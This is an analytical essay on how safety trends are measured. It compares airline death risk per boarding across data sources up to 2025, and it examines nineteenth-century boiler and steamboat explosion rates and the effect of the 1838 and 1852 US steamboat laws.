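Barnett and Jan Reig Torra extended the series to 2022 in a paper summarised in the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The table shows their figures beside the growth in jet flights, calculated from Airbus's counts for the nearest available decade.

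| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Decline rate (r) since the row above | Growth rate (g) of jet flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | – | 15.3% (1965–75) |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 7.6% | 3.0% (1975–85) |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 5.5% | 3.4% (1985–95) |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7.3% | 3.9% (1995–2005) |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 10.7% | 2.8% (2005–15) |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 7.3% | 1.4% (2015–25) |

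The risk fell 39-fold between the first period and the last. Measured between the midpoints, that is 7.7% a year, slightly faster than the researchers' round figure of 7%. The risk fell no more slowly after 1998 than before, although further gains might be expected to become harder as the easiest causes of accidents disappear. The decline also continued through the pandemic. According to Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), the risk was 1 in 11.1 million boardings from January 2018 to February 2020 and 1 in 17 million from March 2020 to the end of 2022.

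The last column understates the growth that matters for deaths, because aircraft now carry more people. From 2008 to May 2015, Barnett counts 217 million flights and 18.9 billion passengers, or about 29 million flights and 2.6 billion passengers a year. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, puts 2025 at 38 million flights and nearly 5 billion passengers (ICAO). Between the two periods, departures grew by about 1.9% a year and boardings by almost 5%. Boardings clearly grew faster, although the two sources may not cover the same flights and Barnett's later average of 102 passengers per flight would narrow the gap.

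This changes the result for earlier decades. According to Cirium, an aviation data company, about 1,000 passengers a year typically died in airliner accidents before 2000. If that number was roughly constant from the 1970s to the 1990s, boardings must have grown about as fast as the risk per boarding fell, at 6.6% a year. Jet flights grew by only 3.2% a year between 1975 and 1995, so safety seems to have improved twice as fast as flights grew, but only about as fast as boardings did. Deaths later fell to an average of 680 a year in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and 137 in the five years to 2024.

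### Safer and more dangerous countries

Few countries have a risk close to the world average. Barnett sorts countries into three groups, and in 2008–17 the risk of death per boarding was 1 in 33.2 million in the safest group, 1 in 7.4 million in the middle group and 1 in 1.2 million in the most dangerous.

Part of this spread comes from how Barnett grouped the countries. He moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group because their safety records in 2008–17 were so good, then calculated each group's risk for the same decade. Sorting countries by the results being measured always exaggerates the differences between groups somewhat. The most dangerous countries had 22 times the risk of the safest under his original grouping, and 28 times after the change.

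In 2018–22 the safest and middle groups both had about one death per 80 million boardings, and the remaining countries had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest. The middle group appears to have caught up, but this is based on very few crashes. Of the 153 passengers who died in the two safer groups, 123 were on a China Eastern flight, and China is in the safest group, so at most 30 deaths were in the middle group. At one death per 80 million boardings, the middle group had at most about 2.4 billion boardings.

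South Korea and India are in the middle group. A Jeju Air crash in December 2024 killed 175 passengers, and the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025 killed about 230 more. Even if the group's airlines carry twice as many passengers in the five years after 2022, these two crashes alone would put the risk at about one in 12 million boardings. That is much closer to the 2008–17 level than to one in 80 million.

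Barnett's measures show opposite trends for the most dangerous group of countries. His 2015 figures show the risk per flight rising from 1 in 800,000 in 2000–07 to 1 in 700,000 in 2008–15. His later figures, reported in MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, show the risk per boarding falling from 1 in 400,000 in 1998–2007 to 1 in 1.2 million in 2008–17. The periods and groupings also differ slightly, so it is hard to say how much these countries improved.

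These averages are a poor guide for choosing between airlines on the same route. For flights between rich and poorer countries in 2000–15, Barnett found a risk of 1 in 2 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 2.5 million on airlines from poorer ones. Those estimates are probably too close, and the crashes too few, to show that either group was safer. The routes and airports may explain more of the difference between countries than the airlines do.

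### What the counts leave out

Boeing's table for 2025 omits the deadliest crash of the year. Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost power shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad and killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. When Boeing published its summary in April 2026, an international study group still classed the cause as unknown or undetermined, and Boeing excludes accidents in that category. Airbus also leaves the crash out under a similar rule, so Boeing's omission is probably not an attempt to protect the record of its own aircraft.

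Adding the crash would raise Boeing's count for 2025 from three fatal accidents to four, and on-board deaths from 67 to 308. Over the whole decade, fatal accidents would rise from 31 to 32, and the rate would still fall by about 59%. On-board deaths for the decade would rise by 22%, from 1,115 to 1,356. The exclusion hardly affects Boeing's trend in fatal accidents but makes its recent death totals unreliable.

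Such omissions can last for years. EgyptAir Flight 804 crashed in 2016, but Boeing added it only recently, after the study group reclassified the cause from unknown to fire. Recent fatal accident rates are therefore more likely to rise than fall as investigators finish their work. Boeing uses the rule because it wants its accident categories to match those the industry uses to set priorities, but a passenger's risk does not depend on whether investigators have found a cause.

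Boeing also permanently excludes sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action. Barnett and Reig Torra include deliberate attacks because they are measuring a passenger's chance of dying, not the safety of the aircraft. They separately estimate that Covid-19 transmission on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people who had not flown but caught the virus from someone who had. Their risk per boarding excludes these deaths.

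Counting only large jets also makes flying look safer. Figures from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, include turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines (IATA (2026)). In 2025 turboprops made about a tenth of the flights but had four of the eight fatal accidents. That is roughly 1.1 fatal accidents per million flights for turboprops and 0.11 for jets, although four accidents of each kind are too few for a precise comparison.

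### The latest rates

The four organisations give different figures for 2025 because they count different things.

| Organisation | Flights covered | Flights | All accidents | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights | Air India 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Jets over 60,000 pounds, except those built in Russia and China | 33.1 million | 36 | 3 | 0.09 | Excluded |
| Airbus | Revenue flights by jets with over 40 passenger seats, including cargo versions | 35.2 million | – | 3 | 0.09 | Excluded |
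| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aircraft over 5,700 kg | 38 million | 85 | 4 | 0.11 | Included |
| IATA | Commercial flights by jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | 38.7 million | 51 | 8 | 0.21 | Included |

IATA counts fewer accidents than ICAO but twice as many fatal ones. Its total is probably lower because it requires major damage to the aircraft, and its fatal count is probably higher because it includes unscheduled flights. Neither count is wrong, but dividing one organisation's accidents by the other's flights, or comparing an early figure from one with a recent figure from the other, could produce a false trend.

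IATA also publishes a "fatality risk", which weights accidents by the share of people on board who die, as Barnett's older measure did. This risk almost tripled from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, even though IATA's rate for all accidents fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights.

The apparent improvement depends on IATA's revision of its 2024 figures. IATA originally reported 46 accidents for that year, a rate of 1.13. It has since raised the count to 54 and lowered its estimate of flights from the 40.6 million in IATA (2025) to 37.9 million. About two-thirds of the resulting increase in the 2024 rate comes from the additional accidents and the rest from the lower flight estimate. Anyone comparing the new rate of 1.32 with the original 1.13 would conclude that flying had become more dangerous. Departures are simple to define, but worldwide totals depend on schedule data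 that IATA keeps correcting.

Inflation also gradually raises the accident count. IATA counts damage as an accident if it exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and has not raised the dollar threshold since 2005. As repairs become more expensive, less serious damage qualifies, so the true improvement is probably greater than the recorded one. Inflation affects the count of fatal accidents less. IATA's five-year average rate for these fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, or 5.2% a year. That is slower than Boeing's 9.2%, but the periods and aircraft differ, and both estimates depend on a few dozen accidents.

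ICAO's death rates provide a rough check on whether Barnett's trend has continued. In 2025, 387 people died, or 78 per billion passengers, which is one death per 12.8 million boardings. The rate for 2024 and 2025 combined was one death per 13.9 million boardings, almost the same as in 2018–22. If the risk had kept falling by 7% a year, it would have reached about one in 19 million by 2025. Judging by these two years alone, the decline seems to have stopped.

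Including 2023 removes most of that impression, because only 72 people died that year, according to ICAO (2025). If flights in 2023 carried as many passengers on average as in 2024, the three years together had one death per 18 million boardings, which is almost exactly on the trend. ICAO's deaths include crew and people on the ground, so the passenger risk was somewhat lower. Since one good year can change the apparent trend from stagnation to continued progress, it will take most of a decade to know which is right.

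## Boiler explosions per installed boiler

A steam boiler holds water heated well above its normal boiling point, kept liquid only by the pressure inside. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) explains how boilers burst. Most often, wear or corrosion weakens the metal until a plate tears at ordinary working pressure. Steam escapes, the pressure drops, and all the hot water begins turning into steam, which widens the tear and throws pieces of the boiler. *Steam*, an 1889 catalogue from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, quotes an estimate that a cubic foot of water at 60 to 70 pounds per square inch holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

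The natural unit of exposure for a boiler on land is the boiler-year, one boiler installed and in use for one year, because a boiler can fail on any day it is in steam and weakens with age. Hours under steam would be a finer measure, but would require a log from every owner.

Counting boiler-years gives a small boiler the same weight as a huge one. An official German count, *Die Dampfkessel im Deutschen Reich*, lists 79,875 stationary boilers on land at the start of 1934. Water-tube boilers, in which the water runs through tubes heated from outside, made up 15% of them but had 46% of the heating surface. Fitch's 1916 paper *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* describes factories in the United States replacing three boilers of 125 horsepower with one of 400 or 500. If the new boiler is as likely to explode as each of the old ones, explosions per boiler stay the same, while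 explosions per horsepower fall by at least two-thirds.

### The British estimate of one in 2,000

In June 1895, after a run of deadly explosions, an MP asked James Bryce, the President of Britain's Board of Trade, to consider compulsory boiler inspection. According to Hansard, Bryce replied that he had no certain information on the number of boilers in use. Assuming 150,000 to 200,000, he estimated that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, as in 1871.

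That is 5 explosions per 10,000 boiler-years, which on Bryce's assumption implies 75 to 100 explosions a year. The number of boilers was no better known in 1870, when witnesses before a parliamentary select committee thought there were between 100,000 and 200,000, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Given both estimates, the number could have doubled in 25 years or fallen by a quarter. When Parliament ordered a return of boiler casualties in 1902, the form in Hansard still had a column for the "Estimated number of boilers in use".

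The way explosions were recorded had also changed. Before the 1880s the only established way to investigate an explosion was a coroner's inquest, which required a death. The Boiler Explosions Act 1882 required both fatal and non-fatal explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade. It exempted domestic boilers, mines, the Crown's boilers and many steamships, but a second Act covered these from 1890. Bryce was therefore comparing a year before compulsory reporting with a year after both Acts had taken effect.

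The size of the break is uncertain, but Bartrip's yearly figures suggest that it was large. They come from the history of an insurance company and average 38 explosions a year in 1881–85. Bryce's rate implies two to two and a half times as many ten years later. The wider law is a more likely explanation than a real doubling of explosions. In Marten's 1866 list, marine boilers account for 39% of the explosions where he knew the type of boiler. At that share, adding ships to a list that lacked them would raise the total by about 65%. The true effect was probably smaller, since explosions on ships killed many people and were harder to overlook.

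If the share of explosions that were recorded doubled between 1871 and 1895 because of these changes, a flat recorded rate would mean that the true rate fell by 2.9% a year. Bryce's figures cannot show whether this happened. As a minister reluctant to legislate, he would have benefited from announcing that boilers had become safer, so he presumably had no better figures.

The insurance company's figures show no visible change after the Act of 1882. They were 36, 36 and 39 for 1880–82 and 42, 37 and 38 for 1883–85. The company may have kept collecting reports in its own way. In that case, the break would be between the private and official counts, and joining them into one series would show a jump in explosions that never happened.

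### A decline that needs no count of boilers

When a count of accidents or deaths falls while exposure rises, the rate must have fallen, even if nobody knows the exact exposure. The British death counts are therefore more informative than Bryce's estimate.

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–49 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| 1850–59 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 2.0 |
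| 1860–69 | 48.3 | 71.0 | 1.5 |
| 1876–80 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 1.4 |
| 1881–85 | 38.4 | 33.0 | 0.9 |

All these averages use Bartrip's figures. They exclude 1871 to 1875 because his counts of explosions and deaths are identical in each of those years, which looks like one column copied over the other.

Between the 1860s and 1881–85, deaths from boiler explosions fell by 4.1% a year and explosions by 1.2%. Bartrip writes that the use of boilers increased dramatically from about 1870, which would mean that both fell faster per boiler. If the number of boilers rose by 2% a year, for example, deaths per boiler fell by 6.1% a year and explosions per boiler by 3.2%. The British record therefore supports a decline per boiler over these two decades, but gives only a minimum for its size.

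Worse recording is unlikely to have produced the fall. Inquests already covered deaths, and the recording of lesser explosions was improving. Marten says that most explosions of one common colliery boiler went unrecorded because they did too little damage to attract attention. Recording more of these minor explosions would lower the number of deaths per recorded explosion, and the table shows such a decline. The true rate of explosions per boiler may therefore have fallen faster than the recorded rate. Bartrip raises the possibility that deaths also fell partly because doctors saved more of the injured.

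A more serious weakness is that the figures come from two sources, the select committee up to 1869 and the insurance company's history after that. Bartrip finds that the two sometimes disagree where they overlap, but that the differences do not change the trends. Other contemporary totals differ more. Hugh Mason, who sponsored the 1882 Act and led a boiler inspection association, told Parliament that there was an explosion every week and a death every four days. That is about 91 deaths a year, while the company's figures average 51 for 1878–81. He may have been averaging over a longer and deadlier period.

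Marten's list had reached 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths by 1866. The select committee's figures for 1800 to 1869 add up to 904 explosions and 1,565 deaths. The marine boilers on Marten's list probably explain much of this difference. Dividing his death count by a guess at the number of factory boilers would greatly exaggerate the danger on land.

Before 1870 the evidence suggests that the accident rate rose. Recorded explosions increased by 7.7% a year between the 1840s and the 1860s, and deaths by 6.1%. Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the horse-power of stationary engines. Part of the rise must come from better recording, since he considers the early counts much too low. He also mentions a suggestion that the early horse-power figures are too high. If they are, there were more deaths per horse-power in the 1840s and the increase afterwards was smaller, which would weaken his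 case, although he thinks it would strengthen it. It is unclear whether boilers became more dangerous between 1840 and 1870.

### Germany and France

German officials counted boilers and, from 1877, also published yearly reports of explosions. Britain did not have both. If the 79,875 boilers of 1934 had exploded at Bryce's rate of one in 2,000, we would expect about 40 explosions that year, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a recorded total of 20 would have been enough to reject the rate. Bryce gave a range for the number of boilers, and it is wide enough that even a perfect count of explosions would leave the rate uncertain by a third.

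France also published yearly bulletins of accidents to steam apparatus in the 1880s. Among its statisticians, Keller wrote about accidents in *Les accidents d'appareils à vapeur* (1890), and Bellet wrote about the spread of steam in *La vapeur en France depuis 50 années* (1892). A series of explosions per 10,000 boilers would require records like these, with explosions and boilers counted for the same years and the same types of boiler. The German total for 1934 gives the number of boilers in a single year, which on its own is not enough to calculate a rate or show a decline.

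### The Hartford counts

Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* argued in 1869 that explosions must be expected to increase as long as the use of steam spread and their causes remained. In the United States, the number apparently stopped increasing within about a decade. The main record comes from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 as the country's first boiler insurer. It counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Babcock & Wilcox give 198 explosions for 1887 and say the annual average over the previous ten years was about the same as in 1880 and 1887.

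Chance alone could produce a change from 170 to 198. *The Locomotive*, the journal of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, counted 161 explosions in 1889 through the end of November, which implies about 176 for the year. The count was rough. For example, explosion number 144 happened in October but is listed under November because the company had not heard of it in time. The list includes explosions at a steelworks, in a threshing engine, on a fishing steamer and in a seven-horsepower brewery boiler. Of the 170 explosions in 1880, 18 were in locomotives and fire engines and 15 were on boats and other floating equipment, so the denominator would have to include those boilers too.

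The Hartford counts thus show that the number of explosions stayed roughly constant. They imply a decline per boiler only if the company did not miss a growing share of explosions and the number of boilers grew, which is a safe assumption for American industry in the 1880s. On those assumptions, the rate fell about as fast as the number of boilers rose, which is the break-even decline. But without a count of boilers, nobody can say whether the rate fell by 2% a year or 8%.

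The number of boilers the company insured is a poor substitute for a national count. Its inspectors visited 9,204 boilers in November 1889, equivalent to about 110,000 visits a year, while its average before 1888 had been under 40,000. Much of that growth must have come from selling more policies. Dividing the number of explosions by the number of boilers the company insured would not give a reliable rate either, because most explosions could have been in boilers it did not insure.

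Insurance prices are an unreliable substitute for the missing count of installed boilers. Fitch reports that the Hartford company at first charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year, and that the average later fell below 1%. The fall may reflect safer boilers, but by 1916 thirteen companies were competing for the business, inspection absorbed about half the premium, and owners were insuring each boiler for larger sums. Any of these could lower the percentage without making an explosion less likely.

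American boilers seem to have caused more accidents than British ones. In 1880 the United States had nearly five times as many recorded explosions as Britain, or nearly four times as many excluding locomotives, fire engines and vessels. Fitch blames the American spirit of "hustle" and the speed of industrial growth. Neither country had a reliable count of boilers, so these figures can't show whether American boilers exploded at a higher rate.

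The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first code for building boilers in 1914. By then Fitch could cite disasters such as the explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, which killed 58 people. The Hartford counts from the 1880s predate the code, so they can't show its effect. Fitch wrote too soon to measure it, because the code applied to new boilers and old ones stayed in service for years. A fair test would compare explosions per boiler-year between boilers built to the code and other boilers of the same age and use. A fall in the national total after 1914 would not be enough to show that the code worked, because electric motors were also beginning to replace steam engines in factories.

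Fitch reports a noticeable drop in locomotive boiler explosions in the "past year or two", after the federal railway regulator took control of their design and inspection. He gives no rate, and two years of data on rare events is weak evidence. The drop is still interesting because most of these boilers were uninsured, so better selection by insurers could hardly have caused it.

### Insured boilers

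Insurers claimed that their inspections prevented explosions, and inspected boilers did have good safety records. But Bartrip reports the suggestion that the owners who paid for inspection were the ones who already looked after their boilers. Bartrip also cites Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company, who estimated that in 1870 private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total.

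Selection of this kind can produce a large difference by itself. Suppose a country has 100,000 boilers. Half belong to careful owners and explode at a rate of one in 4,000 a year, and half belong to careless owners and explode three times as often, so the national rate is one in 2,000. If 20,000 of the careful owners' boilers are insured and inspection achieves nothing, 5 insured boilers explode each year, or one in 4,000. Of the 80,000 uninsured boilers, 45 explode, or one in 1,780, which makes the insured boilers look more than twice as safe.

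Insurers also selected which boilers to cover. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the select committee that his company could not shut down a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of rejected boilers that stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. These explosions counted against the uninsured group, although an inspector had found the danger. Some policies biased the comparison the other way. Owners insured a boiler for a nominal £100 to get cheap inspection, but the insurer did not always think it worth sending anyone, so some insured boilers went uninspected.

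Explosion rates also differed by trade. Woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 American explosions in 1880, more than any other class. Fitch found that their boilers exploded considerably more often than those of street railways and power companies, at least partly because of poor care. Yet the financial loss on street railway and power company boilers was above average. The "loss ratio" that he says declines with inspection refers to the money lost in explosions, which can fall even if the number of explosions does not.

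Figures on defects can also mislead. By 1888 the Hartford company had made 799,582 inspections and found 93,022 dangerous defects. In a catalogue advertising their own design as safer than ordinary boilers, Babcock & Wilcox concluded from these figures that more than one boiler in nine was in a dangerous condition. This assumes that each inspection covered a different boiler and that no boiler had more than one dangerous defect. In November 1889 Hartford's inspectors reported 681 dangerous defects but judged only 36 of the 9,204 boilers they visited unsafe for further use, or about one in 256.

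Inspection could plausibly have prevented many explosions. The select committee of 1871 rejected compulsory inspection partly because it believed that periodic inspection could not catch the causes of a great number of explosions. Its chairman sat on the committee of a private inspection association, and four members of the select committee owned cotton mills. Marten assigned a cause to 649 explosions and attributed 60% of them to wear, faulty construction or internal tubes that collapsed, generally because they were too weak. An inspector could hope to find most of these faults. Nearly all the other explosions involved excess pressure, low water or scale on the plates, which depend more on the person tending the boiler. Marten worked for an insurer that inspected boilers, and he admitted that many of the recorded causes were doubtless wrong, so the 60% is only a rough guide.

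Even so, private inspection on the scale of 1870 cannot explain the fall in British deaths. If the inspected boilers were typical, preventing every explosion among them would have cut deaths by less than a fifth, but deaths fell by more than half between the 1860s and 1881–85. Inspection may have spread after 1870, but Bartrip also lists stronger steel, machine riveting and better-trained workers as possible causes, and the counts do not separate their effects.

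## Steamboat boiler explosions per person-mile, 1825 to 1860

Yearly exposure figures exist for steamboats on the western rivers of the United States (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries), but not for boilers on land. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives boiler explosions and deaths per million person-miles for every year from 1825 to 1860. A person-mile is one person, passenger or crew, carried one mile. The series is unusually useful because it starts in the technology's early years and covers the introduction of two federal safety laws. However, its figures are unusually open to doubt, because the paper is marked as a first draft and its data come from David Denault's unpublished 1993 dissertation.

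### How the person-miles were estimated

The historian Louis Hunter complained in 1949 that nobody could compare the danger of steamboats with that of modern transport without figures for mileage and passengers. In the 1970s the economic historians Erik Haites, James Mak and Gary Walton estimated those figures, and Denault revised them using a newer edition of a directory of American steam vessels. The directory gives each boat's tonnage, which then measured enclosed space, not weight.

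Turning tonnage into person-miles requires knowing how many people the boats carried and how far, and the evidence for that is thin. Atack (1999) explains in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History* that much of it comes from a census official in Louisville, who decided in 1850 that steamboats counted as factories. He recorded the routes, crews, months of operation and passenger revenue of 46 steamboats before he gave up. These were about a tenth of the western fleet, and large boats were overrepresented. Haites, Mak and Walton used his records, which Atack calls almost the only surviving consistent economic data on these boats.

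The exposure figures seem to have been calculated largely from tonnage. From 1855 to 1860, passenger-miles per ton stay within 1% of 9,450, although trade and water levels must have varied more than that. In 1835 the same ratio jumps by 18%, probably because an assumption changed. The series is therefore better evidence for decades than for single years.

The entry for 1830 is wrong, since its passenger and crew mileage exactly repeats the 1828 figure. In every other year, multiplying the published accident rates by the mileage gives a whole number of explosions and deaths, but in 1830 it gives 10.2 explosions and 116.8 deaths. A mileage of 148.6 million would give exactly 15 explosions and 171 deaths, and it fits between the 125 million of 1829 and the 179 million of 1831. A mileage of 99 million would also give whole numbers, but traffic is unlikely to have fallen in a year when tonnage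 grew by 11%. So the published rate for 1830 is probably right and only the printed mileage is wrong.

### Explosions, deaths and traffic

The numbers of explosions and deaths in the table are calculated from the published rates. The last column shows explosions divided by fleet tonnage instead of person-miles.

| Period | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Explosions a year per 100,000 tons |
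|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.45 | 17 | 88 | 37.9 | 196 | 19.1 |
| 1830 (corrected) | 0.15 | 15 | 171 | 101 | 1,151 | 59.6 |
| 1831–35 | 1.37 | 25 | 230 | 18.2 | 167 | 12.5 |
| 1836–40 | 3.09 | 52 | 624 | 16.8 | 202 | 14.3 |
| 1841–45 | 4.39 | 47 | 331 | 10.7 | 75 | 10.6 |
| 1846–50 | 7.18 | 64 | 719 | 8.9 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 1851–55 | 10.87 | 48 | 564 | 4.4 | 52 | 5.7 |
| 1856–60 | 13.71 | 25 | 402 | 1.8 | 29 | 2.5 |

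Between 1825–29 and 1856–60, person-miles grew about thirtyfold, so g was 11.0% a year. Explosions per person-mile fell about twentyfold, so r was 9.8% a year. Because there were so few explosions in each period, r could be anywhere from about 8% to 12% by chance alone. From 1831–35 to 1856–60, g and r were both 9.2%, because each period had 25 explosions.

These averages combine two different phases. Up to 1846–50, g was 13.2% and r was 6.9%, and the number of explosions rose from 17 to 64. Over the next ten years, g fell to 6.5% while r rose to 15.9%, and the number of explosions fell to 25.

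Deaths per person-mile fell more slowly, by 6.1% a year, because the average number of people killed per explosion rose from 5 in the late 1820s to 16 in the late 1850s. Denault attributed this rise to boats becoming larger and carrying more people per ton, as Bernhardt (2008) reports in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*.

Crowding also makes the boilers look safer than they were. If a boat carries twice as many people with the same boilers, its explosions per person-mile halve even though the boilers are just as likely to burst. Person-miles per ton tripled between 1825 and 1860. Explosions per ton fell by 6.6% a year over the whole period, but by only 1.4% a year between 1831–35 and 1846–50, a decline small enough to be chance. The per-ton rate, however, makes boilers look less safe than they were, because boats became faster and ran on more days each year, so each ton of steamboat spent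 more hours under steam. The best measure of boiler safety would be explosions per hour of steaming, which probably fell faster than explosions per ton but more slowly than explosions per person-mile.

The counts of explosions look fairly complete. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* gives an older total of 185 on western waters over about three decades, while Denault's series has 194 in the 24 years to 1848. The death toll is less settled. Hunter estimated about 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848, and Denault found 2,221 in roughly the same years.

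Neither count includes deaths from other kinds of steamboat accidents. According to Atack, about 40% of the boats built before 1849 were lost in accidents, and most of those hit snags (sunken trees). A falling explosion rate therefore doesn't show that steamboat travel as a whole became safer as quickly.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress then passed the first federal safety law for steamboats. *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992) describes the law's rules as loosely worded. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year but had no criteria to apply. Inspectors had little reason to be strict, because their only income from the work was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few people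 sued.

The Act of 1852 created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test every year, filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure to find weak plates. They also licensed engineers and pilots. The law required boiler iron stamped with its quality, an adequate water supply and a safety valve locked against tampering. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, and deaths fell from 238 to 10.

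Langlois and colleagues use regression to separate the effect of the laws from the general trend. Regression estimates how the explosion rate varied with each factor while holding the others fixed. The factors are the year, the average age of the fleet, the average number of people on a boat, and whether the year came after the Act of 1852. Explosions per person-mile were about 65% lower after the Act than the other factors would predict, and deaths about 83% lower. An equivalent term for the Act of 1838 was never statistically significant, so they left it out.

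The timing is evidence that the 1852 Act had an effect. The break was no longer significant when moved to 1848 or 1850, and it was weaker at 1854 or 1856.

The estimated trend is much less reliable. In the main regression, the explosion rate falls by 17.6% a year, far faster than in the raw data, because the model estimates that fuller boats were much more dangerous. Boats became more crowded over time, so the effect of crowding is hard to separate from the trend. In a version without the term for the Act, the annual decline is 9.6% and the effect of crowding disappears.

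Some of the statistics are also wrong or doubtful. The draft reports a value of 5.31 for a test of whether the pattern changed in 1852, apparently because it subtracts a number that it should add. The printed inputs give 3.9, which still exceeds the threshold of 2.71. A second model, which treats explosions as counts like the Poisson model, reports an effect of the 1852 Act 20 times as large as its standard error. But only 47 explosions happened in 1853–60, so in the usual form of such a model that ratio can't exceed about 11.

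The authors also project what would have happened if the pattern of 1825–51 had continued.

| Year | Actual explosions per billion person-miles | Projected | Actual explosions | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 5 | 22 |
| 1854 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 10 | 19 |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 7 | 18 |
| 1856 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3 | 17 |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 1858 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 5 | 15 |
| 1859 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7 | 13 |
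| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6 | 10 |

(The draft's own comparison has slightly higher actual rates for 1854 and 1856 than its main table. The main table's figures are used here because they give whole numbers of explosions.)

The projection implies about 130 explosions over the eight years, nearly three times the 47 that happened. It probably starts too high, since the rate had already fallen to 6.8 in 1851–52. But extending the 6.9% annual decline of the years before 1850 still gives about 103 explosions, more than twice the actual number, so the evidence for a drop after 1852 doesn't depend on the regression.

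By 1860 the gap between 6 explosions and 10 is small enough to be due to chance. The Act may have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway, but that depends on whether the rate would have fallen by the projected 13% a year without it.

The case against the Act of 1838 is weaker than the draft suggests. The explosion rate stayed close to 23 per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, then averaged 10 over the next six years. That is a fall of 57%, whereas a steady decline of 6.9% a year would have produced a fall of about 34%. Between 1839–45 and 1846–52 the rate fell by only about 3% a year. The raw series therefore looks more like two drops, each just after a safety law, than a steady decline.

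The improvement doesn't prove that the first law worked. Congress acted after a run of bad years, and some improvement usually follows a bad run. The rate had also been about 10 in 1831–32, before there was any law. Inspections under the Act were weak, so fear after the *Moselle* disaster is at least as plausible a cause as the Act.

### Pumps, owners and research

The most convincing technical cause of the decline in explosions is a better pump. Most explosions happened at or near landings, where engineers kept up steam to avoid losing time. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The water level could then fall until the fire heated bare metal and weakened it. The "doctor pump", which kept working while the boat was docked, spread in the years just before 1852. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and wrought iron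 replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers at about the same time.

These changes came so close to the Act that yearly data can hardly separate their effects from the Act's. If they had caused most of the decline, a visible drop should appear by 1850 or 1851. The rate was 9.9 in 1850, 5.6 in 1851 and 7.9 in 1852, then 2.2 in 1853. The Act also required an adequate water supply, so it may have worked partly by forcing the remaining owners to buy the pump.

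Langlois and colleagues suggest that ownership also mattered. A sole owner should supervise a crew better than many owners would, because he keeps the full benefit of his effort. They describe ownership as becoming more concentrated throughout the period, but their figures show this only after 1840. Groups of five or more owned 24% of boats in 1830, 32% in 1840 and 14% in 1860.

The effect of research is harder to assess. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate explosions, which it did partly by blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Its experiments disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen, and they showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But only 500 copies of the separate report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. A government report of 1849 included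 long extracts, and 10,000 copies of it were printed.

It is also unclear which part of the 1852 Act reduced explosions. Langlois and colleagues give most credit to the hydrostatic test. They put the legal limit on working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, while Bernhardt puts it at 150 and reports that boats usually ran at 175 to 200. If the lower limit is right, inspectors tested boilers at up to 165 pounds, which is less than many boilers carried in service. Bernhardt also describes an alarm for overheated boilers that the Treasury had installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers hated the alarm, it apparently did not work well, and it had fallen out of use by the early 1860s. It is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

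### Did regulation rescue a failing system?

The draft's title is a reply to an older essay, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), in which the historian John G. Burke describes how unregulated steamboating failed and how public outcry and expert opinion pushed a reluctant Congress into effective regulation. People at the time made a similar case, arguing in a document printed by the U.S. Congress that insurance reduced the owners' risk but not the public's, so the owners' self-interest was not enough to protect passengers.

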